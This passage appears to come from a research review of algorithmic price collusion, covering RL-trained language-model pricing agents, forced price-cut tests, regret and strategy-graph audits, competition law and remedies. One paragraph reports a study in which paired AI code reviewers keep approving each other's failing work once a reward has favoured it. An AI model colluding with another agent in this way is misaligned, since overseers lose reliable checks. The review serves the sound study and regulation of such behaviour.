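Only four of the nine runs against the cheating rival produced pairs in which a 10 per cent cut lost money, and in two of those four the loss was small. In three other runs, the agents kept the high price and copied the cut, but the cut was still profitable. In the remaining two runs, prices fell to cost or below in many or all of the sessions.

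The price cut nearly breaks even, which explains why similar agents gave different results. A firm that cuts its price from 2.00 to 1.80 gains 0.395 in the first period. If it returns to 2.00 while its rival charges 1.80, it loses 0.434 in the next period. At a discount factor of 0.95, the net loss is 0.02.

The result depends on what the firms do next. If both stay at 1.80, each earns slightly less than before in every period, and by the demand formula the loss totals 0.18 over the nine periods that Tran and Yu count, the same as in the first run. If each firm instead keeps copying the other's last price, they take turns being the cheaper one. Tran and Yu calculate that the deviating firm then gains 0.20 over nine periods but would lose 0.18 if the exchange continued forever. The number of runs that count as enforcing therefore depends partly on how many periods are counted.

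In a re-run of the first pair, cuts of 2 and 5 per cent were profitable even when the rival matched them, so the pair is not in equilibrium. Both firms gain from lowering their prices together by a few cents because twice cost is slightly above the monopoly price. A cut of 20 per cent lost more than a full period's Nash profit.

Tran and Yu also trained the first run's agent for another 50 rounds against a copy of itself. The agents kept the high price and still matched a cut at once, but the effect now faded, and a 10 per cent cut became slightly profitable. Other models trained against the same rival enforced a high price in three of nine pairs. Two of the seven Qwen3-0.6B pairs that had held a high price no longer did so when all amounts were multiplied by ten, as in a change of currency.

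### The price war that agents do not try

An agent could earn more by fighting the cheating rival than by matching its price cuts. Tran and Yu programmed the rival to stop cheating for ten periods if the agent answered a cut with a price at least 0.1 below both the static Nash price and the cut price. Such a price war costs the agent 0.27 in the period when it fights. Over 16 periods, an agent that held the monopoly price and fought after each cut would have earned 5 per cent more than one that matched the cuts, but no language model learned to do this without help.

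The agents hardly ever tried fighting a price cut, and this was a bigger obstacle than the delay before the benefit arrives. Tran and Yu calculated that fighting early in a session would have earned the agent about one period's Nash profit more than matching, so GRPO would have rewarded it. But in each of the nine runs, the agent fought only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers to a cut. Larger untrained models were no more likely to fight, with four Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters doing so twice in 31,543 answers.

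Matching is much easier for an agent to discover than a price war, because the agent only has to repeat the rival's last price, which the prompt shows. The price needed for a war does not appear in the prompt.

PPO, the other training method that Tran and Yu used, compares each result with a learned forecast instead of a group average, so it can learn even when all eight sessions give the same result. Its agents also matched the price cuts and almost never responded with a price war. Q-learners, which try every available price, learned to respond with a price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had thirty times as much experience. With an amount of experience closer to GRPO's, they learned it in one run of 50. They could not have learned it on the standard grid of 15 prices, because the lowest price, 1.43, is too high to count as a price war.

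Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the agent's responses to a rival's price cut with a price war, and updated the model as if it had chosen the war itself. The agent learned to start price wars in all four runs, and did so in 30 to 58 per cent of its unforced responses. It did not learn this when they left the forced wars out of the update. When they forced the same low price at moments when the rival had not cut, the agent mostly learned to charge that price unprovoked.

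Even so, the price war that the agent had learned rarely protected a high price when it faced a copy of itself. All four pairs settled at about twice their cost, a price that the cheating rival had never charged. In three pairs, the agents only matched a 10 per cent cut from that price, and the cut was profitable. Two of these three started a price war after a larger cut from the monopoly price, where the rival's cuts had started in training, and the third did so only early in a session. In the fourth pair, the agents started a price war wherever Tran and Yu tested them, and a 10 per cent cut lost 2.17.

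A related experiment shows how strongly these models anchor on a price in the prompt. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to every prompt, a price low enough to count as a price war in response to any cut. Untrained Qwen3-0.6B, which otherwise almost never charged 1.34, opened at that price in 51 per cent of sessions. With the same line added, 12 of 19 trained agents charged 1.34 instead of their learned price in at least 90 per cent of periods. So the agents readily charged a war price when they saw it in the prompt, but not in response to a cut.

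### The same test in a trading market

Tran and Yu repeated the tests in a market where traders privately learn an asset's value and then place orders. Large orders move the price against all of them, so two traders do best jointly if both trade cautiously. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, Q-learners scored 0.86, but when one was forced to place an aggressive order, its rival did not react, so the deviation was profitable. Tran and Yu attribute this to over-pruning. Qwen3-0.6B, trained against itself, learned to place an order equal to the value shown in its prompt, and did the same when it traded alone. In one market this earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would. In 140 tests of prompted models without instructions to punish, 2 responses were significantly above zero, no more than chance would produce. Models without reasoning hardly adjusted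 their orders to the volume of other trading, so the same pair of Qwen3-8B traders scored −5.10 in a thin market and 1.37 in a busy one. The test detected traders with instructions to punish if they could see each other's orders. When they saw only the total of all orders, they treated random trading as cheating, and the test found no significant response to a real deviation.

### How far the results extend

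The trained models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and were trained for about 100,000 periods of play, while the Q-learners were trained for millions. Larger models or longer training might produce strategies that did not appear here. There were also few runs: four of the nine pairs were enforcing, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent.

The test covers only deviations that last one period. An agent that tolerates a brief price cut but retaliates against a lasting one would look harmless. A longer deviation might also be profitable against an agent that punishes single cuts, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found for Q-learners. Nobody can calculate the most profitable longer deviation against GPT-5.2, so the fact that it matches single cuts does not show that undercutting it would never be profitable. Tran and Yu also chose the two sessions for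 the GPT-5.2 re-test after seeing the prices in those sessions.

GPT-5.2 was the only commercial model in the pricing tests, but other models have also set high prices. Lee and Park score outcomes on a scale where zero is the static Nash level. Under one of their prompts, they report median scores of 0.54 for GPT-5 and 1.14 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest score was 1.161 for both models under both prompts, which could mean that the agents hit a price ceiling or favoured the same round number. Changing the currency and forcing a price cut would help to show whether these prices come from anchoring, punishment or both.

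No one appears to have independently replicated Tran and Yu's October 2026 preprint yet. The closest comparison is *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), which also saved the histories of language-model agents and resumed them under different conditions, but in a task without prices. Two agents checked each other's code under a rule that neither could satisfy, while a reward favoured approving the work anyway. Once pairs had begun to approve each other's work, Cahyono told them the rewards had stopped. Both agents still approved in 56, 97 or 100 per cent of episodes, depending on the model.

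GPT-5.2, by contrast, stopped matching price cuts in full when it was instructed to count only current profit. The two results are compatible because agents that keep approving work without a reward are acting out of habit, not enforcing anything. Wiping the agents' memory ended the approvals in every case. But Cahyono's result suggests that changing the objective may not stop other models' pricing behaviour as readily as it stopped GPT-5.2's.

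Cahyono also tried the method in a pricing market, using Fish and colleagues' prompts and the model GPT-6-Luna. The trial was not usable because agents without any history did not price competitively either, so Cahyono could not tell whether the experienced agents were persisting in collusion or just continuing as before.

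## Testing for collusion from market data and an algorithm's own records

Forcing an agent to deviate requires controlling the agents or at least having a copy of them. A competition authority usually has only market prices and whatever records the sellers keep. From these it can learn that prices rose or that a seller passed up profit, but seldom why.

### Petrol stations with pricing software

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. According to Bichler and colleagues, Assad and coauthors (2024) found that margins rose by 28 per cent in local markets with two stations when both adopted pricing software. Prices did not change where a station had no local competitor.

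The stations without competitors serve as a control. If the software had raised margins only by estimating demand better, margins should have risen at these stations too, so the increase seems to depend on having a competitor. But it could still come from a failure to compete, which also requires a competitor. Two programs can overprice because they learn in step or because each leaves the other out of its demand estimate, and neither can happen at a station without competitors.

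Separating the two diagnoses requires knowing what happens when a station cuts its price for a reason unrelated to its rival, such as a cheaper delivery or a typing error. Daily sales figures would show whether the cut still raised the station's profit after the rival reacted. If it did, and the station returned to its old price anyway, the station was probably failing to compete. If the rival's reaction made the cut unprofitable, that reaction would count as enforcement only if it exceeded the best-response baseline. This is hard to show for petrol, because drivers switch easily and even a station that cared only about today's profit would match or undercut a cheaper neighbour. The software's logs would help by showing whether the program had ever tried a low price while its rival's price was high.

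*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) cites work by Calder-Wang and Kim that associates shared rental-pricing software with higher US rents during economic recoveries. This evidence is complicated by the fact that landlords who use the same program may also be pooling information through it, which independent learning agents do not do.

### Regret and calibrated regret

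A seller's own records allow a more exact test, based on regret. Ordinary regret compares what a seller earned with what the best single price would have earned over the same rounds. Calibrated regret compares it with the best replacement rule, which can swap each price the seller charged for a different one. If the seller charged pₜ in round t, and σ is a replacement rule, then over T rounds

regret = max over p of (1/T) Σ [profit at p − profit at pₜ]

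calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [profit at σ(pₜ) − profit at pₜ]

Both measures keep the rivals' prices in each round as they actually were.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives an example in which the two measures disagree. Two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys whichever offers the better deal, if either is worth its price. Competing sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55. Instead, seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at less than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. The table gives seller 1's profit under this and other pricing rules, calculated from the distribution of buyers.

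| Seller 1's prices | Profit per buyer |
|---|---|
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.66 for others (actual) | 0.178 |
| 0.52 for everyone (best single price) | 0.177 |
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.60 for others | 0.191 |
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.52 for others | 0.197 |

No single price would have earned seller 1 more than it made, so it has no ordinary regret. Its calibrated regret is 0.019, or about 11 per cent of its profit, because it could have earned that much more by replacing 0.66 with 0.52 and still charging low-value buyers 0.30. Hartline and colleagues use calibrated regret because a test based on ordinary regret would not flag the high price.

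Ordinary regret can also miss high prices when no seller has private information. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* constructs a market in which one seller steers another into high prices for a constant share of rounds. The second seller uses a common kind of learner that favours prices with the best average record. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, yet their ordinary regret shrinks to zero.

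### A test of plausible non-collusion

Hartline and colleagues turn calibrated regret into an audit that a regulator could apply to one seller at a time:

1. The regulator sets a range of plausible unit costs and a target level of regret.
2. In each round, the seller's algorithm assigns a probability to every price and draws one. The seller records the probabilities, the price drawn and the resulting sales.
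3. The regulator estimates what every price would have sold. For the price drawn, it divides the sales by that price's probability, and for all other prices it enters zero. If a price has a probability of 5 per cent and would sell 0.4 units, the entry is 8 in one round out of 20 and zero in the rest, which averages 0.4.
4. For each plausible cost, the regulator calculates the largest gain from any replacement rule. It keeps the cost that gives the smallest such gain, which is the reading of the data most favourable to the seller.
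5. It adds a margin of error, which is larger if the seller explored less.
6. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice the target.

The seller can keep its program and its rivals' prices to itself, but it has to give every price some probability in every round. A seller whose algorithm doesn't do this can choose prices at random in a small share of rounds, which slightly reduces its profit.

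The margin of error makes the audit very demanding. If the seller always gives each of k prices a probability of at least π, the margin after T rounds is

k × (highest price) × (1/π + 1) × √(2 ln(2k²/α) / T)

where α is the accepted chance of error. Consider the unresponsive pair from the first section, in which each agent charges 1.78 and misses a gain of 0.031 per period. To catch it, the regulator has to set the pass mark below 0.031. With the standard grid of 15 prices, a probability of at least 1 per cent for each price and an α of 5 per cent, the margin alone stays above 0.031 for about 170 billion periods. Until then even a perfectly competitive seller would fail. At one price per second, that is more than 5,000 years.

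*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* acknowledges that its version also needs a lot of data and is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales. Its main change is to drop the rule that the seller must use every price, since a seller may have harmless reasons to avoid some, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. For prices with no chance of being drawn, the auditor assumes the highest sales compatible with the record. Sales cannot rise with price, so an untried price can sell at most as much as the next lower price that the seller did try.

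This puts the burden of proof on the seller. If a seller in the standard market has only ever charged 1.78, the auditor must allow that 1.74 might have sold to every buyer, for a profit of 0.74 instead of 0.322, so the seller fails the audit. A seller that had only ever charged the static Nash price would also fail, because nothing in its record rules out a large gain from charging less.

The revised paper also shows how a seller with high prices can pass the audit. In its audits of simulated Q-learners that had reached high prices, regret was high if the regulator knew their cost precisely, but low if the plausible range extended far above the true cost. The same can happen in the standard market, where the demand formula implies that a firm with a unit cost of about 1.35 would charge 1.78 against a rival charging the same price. A regulator that considers 1.35 plausible therefore cannot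 tell the unresponsive pair, whose true cost is 1, from two competing firms with high costs.

### Why punishers and failed learners get the same result

Suppose the regulator knows the true cost and has enough data. Three different agents might each charge 1.78 against a rival that also charges 1.78:

| Agent | Calibrated regret per period | Would a lasting price cut have paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes price cuts, and so does its rival | 0.031 | No |
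| Does not punish, but its rival does (deterred agent) | 0.031 | No |
| Never tried a lower price, and its rival would not react | 0.031 | Yes |

All three fail by the same amount because calibrated regret measures what an agent could have earned against the prices its rival actually charged, and those prices are the same in every row. The rows differ in how the rival would have reacted to a price cut, which the calculation leaves out. The audit therefore detects when an agent fails to optimise against observed conditions, whether or not a threat caused the failure.

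The audit can also fail sellers that nobody would suspect of collusion, because a seller that charges too little has regret as well. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that a seller may fail without colluding, but consider the standard fair because algorithms that meet it are readily available. A program that contains a rule for retaliating passes if the prices it charged were close to the best available, because the audit covers only what happened in one run, not what the program might have done.

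A different measure, policy regret, accounts for rivals' reactions by comparing a seller's profit with what the seller would have earned under another policy once its rivals had responded. A deterred agent has high calibrated regret but little or no policy regret, whereas an agent that missed a profitable price cut has both kinds of regret. Hartline and colleagues reject policy regret as a standard because sellers could meet it while using threats to keep prices high. For diagnosis, though, comparing the two measures is useful because it helps distinguish these two kinds of agent.

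The audit's records could help estimate that difference. Each low price that the seller draws at random is a small forced deviation, unrelated to market conditions. If the regulator added rivals' prices to the record, it could compare what rivals did after these random cuts with what they did after ordinary prices. But giving each of 15 prices a 1 per cent chance of being drawn at random means that the seller prices at random in 15 per cent of rounds, which may break up the collusion under investigation.

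Regret audits may also work poorly in other kinds of market. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that, under certain conditions, the audits did not separate coordinated from honest bidding in auctions.

### High prices without threats

If every seller has vanishing calibrated regret, prices become competitive in the markets that this literature studies, but the result can be very different if only one seller does. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market with no production costs in which the cheaper of two sellers serves all buyers. Prices run from nearly 0 to 1, and buyers always buy, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm, whose regret per round shrinks to zero whatever its rival does. The other, the optimiser,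 takes the learner's algorithm into account when it chooses its pricing strategy.

Even an optimiser that draws a random price between 0 and 1 each round, ignoring the learner, raises prices. A learner charging p makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. The learner settles near 0.5 and earns 0.25 per round. The optimiser makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.5, and earns 0.125 per round. Buyers pay 0.375 on average instead of almost nothing.

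The optimiser can do better with a different distribution of prices. It sets the chance that its price exceeds p to 0.37/p, for any p between 0.37 and 1. (The exact value of 0.37 here is 1/e, where e is about 2.718.) A learner charging p in that range earns p × 0.37/p = 0.37, so it gains nothing by charging less. With a slight adjustment to the distribution, a price just below 1 becomes the learner's best choice. The optimiser undercuts that price in about 63 per cent of rounds and also earns 0.37 on average. Buyers therefore pay about 0.74 on average, which agrees with the numerical results of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues for grids of up to 200 prices.

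The optimiser cannot be threatening the learner, because its prices do not depend on anything the learner does. Neither seller is making a mistake. The learner is playing a best reply to a fixed distribution. If the learner's algorithm has vanishing calibrated regret, the optimiser has no appreciably better strategy, even among strategies that react to past prices. The two algorithms are therefore in equilibrium. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the view that high prices require either threats or a failure to optimise, and suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to expand.

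The learner's ability to adapt deters the optimiser from undercutting it. In any one round, the optimiser could charge slightly less than the learner and earn almost 1. If it did so in every round, the learner would sell more at lower prices and would start to undercut the optimiser. This is the causal link between a firm's price and its rival's future prices that Harrington's definition of collusion refers to. But the learner lowers its price only because doing so is profitable, so its response is not enforcement.

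A definition of collusion based on punishment can exclude this case, as long as nobody concludes that every high price without punishment is a failure to compete. Widening the definition to include any reaction that deters a price cut would have a drawback, because ordinary competitors that adapt to each other would partly fit the wider definition.

Forced-deviation tests can also mislead in this case. Freezing the learner's policy would remove the adaptation that deters the optimiser from cutting its price, so every price cut would look profitable. A single forced cut would be misleading even with learning switched on, because a learner that weighs its whole history hardly responds to one round. An experimenter would have to keep the price low for a long time while the learner keeps learning.

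A regret audit does better here. The learner passes, but the optimiser fails because it could have earned about 0.6 more per round against the prices the learner actually charged. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* gives this reply and adds that two sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret while charging high prices. Auditing only the seller with the learning algorithm would miss the problem.

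The theory also depends on the sellers using different pricing methods. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive when both sellers use learners that favour the best average record. In their model, sellers can see each other's price probabilities and total demand is fixed, so no buyer leaves the market when prices rise. The result extends to smoother demand if buyers are sensitive enough to price differences, although the proofs guarantee much lower prices than 0.74.

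### Auditing the graph of a policy's responses

An authority might also obtain frozen copies of the sellers' policies, or permission to query them, but no code or training data. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose an audit for this situation, using the kind of graph described in the section on forced price cuts, in which an arrow leads from each pair of prices to the pair the sellers would set next. Their measures depend only on the pattern of arrows, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate demand or the competitive price.

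They derived the measures from a version of the standard market with three prices, which has nine states and 101 known Nash equilibria. In one competitive equilibrium, all nine states lead straight to the low price. In a typical collusive one, a deviation leads first to a state in which both firms charge the low price, and only from there back to the high price. This suggested three signs of collusion:

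- A bottleneck: many return paths run through a single state.
- Few direct entries: only a few states lead to the usual prices in one step.
- Long return paths: prices take more steps to get back.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners on a grid of 15 prices, with discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. Across all pairs, the profit gain had a correlation of +0.67 with the size of the bottleneck, −0.67 with the number of direct entries and +0.57 with the length of the return paths. The range of discount factors explains part of these correlations, since more patient agents had both higher profits and different graphs. But patience does not explain all of the bottleneck's correlation, which was +0.73 among pairs with a discount factor of 0.95. The correlations also had the same signs when Eschenbaum and Meylahn used a different learning algorithm and when they added rematched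 pairs to the sample.

A correlation of 0.67 means that the measure accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation in profit gain. Even a higher correlation would not settle the cause, because profit gains can come from either collusion or failure to compete. For example, all 225 states of the unresponsive pair, which Chica and colleagues would call naive collusion, lead straight to 1.78. The graph therefore has the same shape as in the competitive equilibrium, but the profit gain is about 0.86. The measure gives the wrong idea of this pair's profit, though it correctly indicates that the pair does not punish price cuts. Correlating the measures with the loss from a forced price cut would better test whether they detect deterrence.

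The signs can also appear without punishment. If prices climb back gradually after a disturbance, the last step before the usual price may lie on nearly every return path, and this step looks the same as a price war under a measure that ignores prices. Few direct entries and a large bottleneck are not independent evidence, since return paths must converge when only a few states lead to the usual prices. Long return paths are even weaker evidence, since pairs with random tables took longer to return than trained pairs in the experiment by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso.

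The measures miss permanent punishment. Under a trigger strategy, most states lead to permanently low prices, so the graph looks competitive even if the firms are charging the high price. Eschenbaum and Meylahn class 28 equilibria in the three-price market as competitive, but 27 of them contain a high price protected by permanent punishment. They report that Q-learners rarely learn such strategies, but a firm could program one.

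Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe their method as a screen, not a finding of collusion. They offer no cutoff that applies across markets, and note that a bottleneck may reflect an operational constraint or an arbitrary response in a state the agents rarely visited. The method also requires every firm's policy, and the number of states grows quickly. Two firms that each choose among 15 prices have 225 states if they remember one period and 50,625 if they remember two. For the language-model agents described earlier, an auditor could not draw the full graph.

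If the graph is small enough to draw, an auditor with estimates of demand and cost could test for deterrence directly by calculating the best deviation, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did.

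## What each diagnosis implies for law and oversight

Competition law mostly deals with how firms came to charge high prices. The diagnoses in the earlier sections concern what keeps prices high, so neither learned punishment nor failed learning fits the law easily.

### The agreement requirement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts read this as a ban on agreements to limit competition. As Judge Richard Posner wrote, Section 1 "does not require sellers to compete". Harrington explains that an agreement requires a mutual understanding among the firms. Even a mutual understanding is not enough, because courts also consider how the firms reached it. Plaintiffs who win almost always have evidence that the firms communicated.

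A British case shows the kind of evidence that courts and authorities rely on. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* describes two sellers of celebrity posters on Amazon, whom the Competition and Markets Authority pursued in 2016. They had programmed their software to undercut every rival except each other. When the software malfunctioned, their employees complained to each other in emails that made the agreement explicit.

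Learning programs can reach the same prices without any emails. In Harrington's story of the two managers, neither knows that the other has installed a learning program. If the programs learn to punish price cuts, they are colluding in the economist's sense, but the managers have made no agreement, so Harrington concludes they have not broken the law. If the programs are instead failing to compete, they don't even have a common scheme.

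European Union law is slightly broader, because Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, still finds a gap in the law where self-learning algorithms coordinate prices without human input.

In a 2020 policy article, Calvano and colleagues wrote that most countries tolerate tacit collusion, meaning collusion without an agreement, because authorities regard it as rare, hard to detect and hard to remedy. All three reasons may be weaker for algorithms, which could collude better than people do. An authority can also test algorithms in a simulated market and tell firms to stop using the ones that collude. Klein (2020), in *(Mis)understanding Algorithmic Collusion*, likewise argues that courts could devise a remedy because they can, in principle, look inside an algorithm.

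*The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) goes further and argues that US law already reaches tacit collusion by algorithms, because the reasons for tolerating it among people do not apply to algorithms. Even if courts accepted this argument, the law would probably not cover a failure to compete. Sethi describes tacit collusion as firms watching and matching each other's behaviour, and an agent that charges 1.78 whatever its rival does is doing neither.

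### Harrington's proposal to prohibit certain algorithms

Harrington's solution, as Hartline and colleagues summarise it, is to prohibit pricing algorithms that have certain properties. Authorities would look for those properties by reading an algorithm's code or by feeding it simulated inputs and observing its prices. They would no longer need evidence that the firms had communicated.

Such a law has to define carefully what it forbids, because a ban on lowering prices after a rival does would outlaw ordinary competition. *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (Dorner, 2021) distinguishes costly from non-costly punishment. Only costly punishment, which sacrifices current profit, is strong evidence of collusion. This standard is close to the best-response baseline.

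Reading a pricing agent's code would rarely reveal whether it punishes rivals. Any punishment by a Q-learner is in the table of estimates it learns after the code is written, not in the code itself. Hartline and colleagues add that a deep neural network's source code reveals little about its behaviour, and that inspection needs costly experts and could expose trade secrets.

Testing the algorithm's responses is more promising, but Hartline and colleagues doubt that it can clear an algorithm. A pricing program may take so many inputs that a regulator can try only a tiny fraction of them, and real market inputs may differ from simulated ones. They also cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that a firm could hide the forbidden behaviour from the test.

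Testing an algorithm in a simulated market, or sandbox, before it goes into use has the further problem that a new Q-learner has not yet learned any response to a price cut. The regulator would have to train it first, and the result would depend on the rival it trained against. Tran and Yu's small language model learned to match price cuts when trained against a rival that cheated, but learned no reaction when trained against a copy of itself. A sandbox test can therefore show that an algorithm can punish price cuts, but passing the test does not guarantee how the algorithm will behave later. Testing frozen copies of agents already in use, together with the rivals they learned against, would more closely reflect their actual conduct.

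### Rules on shared software

Most recent enforcement concerns competitors that use the same software or pool their data. The best-known US defendant is RealPage, whose pricing software landlords use to set rents. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the Department of Justice reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its RealPage case. A federal court also let a group of states pursue their claims. The department advised firms to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go.

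The agencies interpret agreement broadly when firms share software. Under the "starting point" theory described in Mondaq's *Enforcers' Intensifying Focus On Algorithmic Pricing Tools*, competitors may be coordinating if they agree to use the same algorithm to generate benchmark prices, even if they charge different prices. Courts vary in their approach, but according to PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*, they have been more receptive to claims about pooled confidential data than to claims about public information or a firm's own data.

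California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", defined as a method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. The data may be public (Alston & Bird, 2025). The main prohibition still depends on an agreement, because it applies to use "as part of a contract, combination in the form of a trust, or conspiracy" (quoted in Morgan Lewis, *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard*, 2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325* (2025), an official analysis of an earlier draft, likewise describes the bill as a clarification about price-fixing conspiracies.

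The act also prohibits coercing someone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price, and makes it easier to bring a case. According to Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, a complaint no longer has to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. But it also quotes a statement that firms using their own proprietary tools remain unaffected. New York's law is narrower. Adams James, Ohana and Smith cite it in *AB 325 and SB 763* as an example of rules limited to residential property.

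Language models could make it harder to tell shared software from independent software. If two firms give the same commercial model each other's public prices, the model appears to fit California's definition of a common pricing algorithm. But using it would not seem to break the law unless there was also an agreement or coercion.

European authorities have described the risk from independent agents more clearly than they have regulated it. Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices* reports that the European Commission addresses algorithmic pricing in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors and treats it as an enforcement priority. The CMA warns that algorithms reacting predictably to market events may make tacit coordination easier. It also says in its paper on AI agents that interactions between competitors' agents may reduce competitive pressure. Neither warning removes the need to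 prove an agreement or concerted practice.

Harrington has also proposed an economic test for an unlawful agreement to adopt a third party's algorithm. According to Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, under such an agreement the algorithm's prices rise as more firms adopt it, and adopters charge more on average than non-adopters. Prices could also rise with adoption when there is no agreement, since the rise in German petrol margins would fit independent programs that fail to compete with each other.

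### Matching remedies to diagnoses

The evidence from forced price cuts and agents' records points to different remedies for different causes:

| Diagnosis | Supporting evidence | Remedy | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced | The rival's response exceeds the best-response baseline and makes the cut unprofitable | Discourage retaliation or replace one agent | Prices stay high without punishment, or agents learn to punish again |
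| Deterred | The agent avoids cuts because its rival punishes them, but ignores cuts itself | Replace the punishing rival and let the agent relearn | The agent never tries a cut against its new rival |
| Under-explored | The agent has rarely tried a cut that would be profitable | More exploration, or updates for untried prices | Patient agents use the experience to learn punishment |
| Correlated learning | The agent's past cuts mostly coincided with its rival's | Independent price trials or staggered price changes | Agents that see current prices still keep prices high |
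| Anchored | The price index changes with the currency unit | Change the prompt or the model | The agent anchors on another number |

A market may need more than one remedy, because two agents can have different diagnoses and one agent can have several.

### Removing retaliation from learning agents

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, tested what happens when Q-learners lose the incentive to punish. Their method compares the prices an agent charges after its rival has priced low with those it charges after its rival has priced high. The difference between the two sets of prices, D, runs from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. The agent then learns from

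profit − λ × D

where profit is a share of monopoly profit and λ sets the size of the penalty. An agent that always charged 1.78 after a high price and 1.54 after a low one would have a D of 1. With λ at 0.2, it would lose a fifth of monopoly profit in every period.

The penalty alone only partly reduced the profit gain from 0.88, its level without intervention. Yet when Sivachandran and Paleja forced one agent to cut its price, its rival no longer reacted. Prices had stayed somewhat high without the threat of retaliation that was supposed to support them. They had anticipated that the agents might fail to compete, with both settling on a high price regardless of what the other did.

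They therefore added a second component. Every 100 periods, each agent learned from five invented experiences in which it cut its price and its rival did not retaliate. These experiences had little effect on their own, but together with the penalty they reduced the profit gain to 0.003. With a larger penalty, the combination also brought profits close to the competitive level in a market with three firms. It substantially reduced profits among neural-network agents as well.

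The invented experiences alone had a small effect, which is some evidence that the agents' original prices did not result simply from ignorance of what a price cut earns. The two components together address both diagnoses, so a regulator could apply them without first deciding which diagnosis is correct. But the invented experiences require the demand formula, which a real seller does not have. The method also removes nearly all of a firm's extra profit, so no firm would want to install it, and a regulator would have to require it of every seller.

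The penalty also discourages ordinary competition, since a firm that follows its rival's prices only to maximise current profit has a D above zero too. This does little harm in a simulation where costs and demand never change, but in a real market it could make sellers slower to respond to a cheaper rival. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a large enough penalty removes punishment from any equilibrium of a certain type between two agents. Under the demand formula, the proof applies only if λ is at least about 1, so only the simulations support the weights of 0.2 and 0.5.

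Hiding rivals' actions from the agents also weakens punishment, but in the same study this only partly reduced collusion in a market where firms choose quantities. It would not help against agents like those of Schlechtinger and colleagues, which priced high without seeing their rivals' prices.

### Platform rules and new partners

An online marketplace can encourage price cuts by giving cheaper sellers more visibility. Sivachandran and Paleja tested two rules proposed by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest. The first uses only current prices to determine which seller buyers see, and the second also uses past prices.

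One simple rule of this kind is for the platform to show only the cheaper seller, or both if their prices are equal. In the standard market, this raises a firm's gain from the best one-period cut below the monopoly price from 0.07 to about 0.21. But it also makes price wars harsher, because firms competing for the only visible place will lower their prices to cost and earn nothing. A firm loses 0.34 in one period of such a war, which would still deter a patient firm from making the cut. On the standard grid, where no price is below 1.43, the loss is only about 0.13 and no longer deters the cut. Simulations on that grid may therefore make the rule look more effective than it would be.

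Agents trained under Johnson and colleagues' rules had profit gains of 0.07 and 0.04 when Sivachandran and Paleja moved them to the ordinary market. Prices had fallen less than these figures suggest. After training under the first rule, one firm charged 1.45 on average and the other 1.72, which gives a price index of 0.24. After training under the second, the index was about 0.15. These measurements show what the agents retained from training once they were in the ordinary market. They don't show what buyers would pay while a rule was in force.

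Replacing one firm's algorithm could break up a convention between two particular agents, though perhaps only until the new pair learns to coordinate. It may not work on agents like Tran and Yu's price-matchers, which kept prices high with an unfamiliar partner. If the replaced agent had deterred its rival by punishing price cuts, the rival may keep its price unchanged, so a regulator would have to make sure that the rival tries lower prices against the new agent.

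### Correcting what agents learn

A regulator could require agents that have explored too little to try more prices or to calculate what untried prices would have earned, but neither remedy is reliable when the agents are patient and have a memory. Longer exploration raised profits in Calvano and colleagues' three-firm market, and some of Asker and colleagues' agents colluded even though they updated every estimate. A regulator that required more exploration would therefore need to repeat the forced-cut test afterwards.

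Sellers whose price trials are correlated need to make them independent, and more exploration on the same schedule would not do that. Sellers that estimate demand should also include their rivals' prices. Klein notes that pricing software often considers only identical competing products, so this omission may be common. Staggered price changes are easier to order, but Conjeaud and colleagues found that staggering did not lower profits when agents could see their rival's current price.

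### Prompts, penalties and entry

With language-model agents, a regulator could also intervene in the prompt. Garra compared three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents under Fish and colleagues' two task wordings, with seven runs for each combination. The first was a warning in the prompt that the market was monitored. The second was a penalty for high prices, imposed without telling the agents. The third was a new seller that drew its prices at random around the old static Nash price. The table gives average prices over the last 50 periods.

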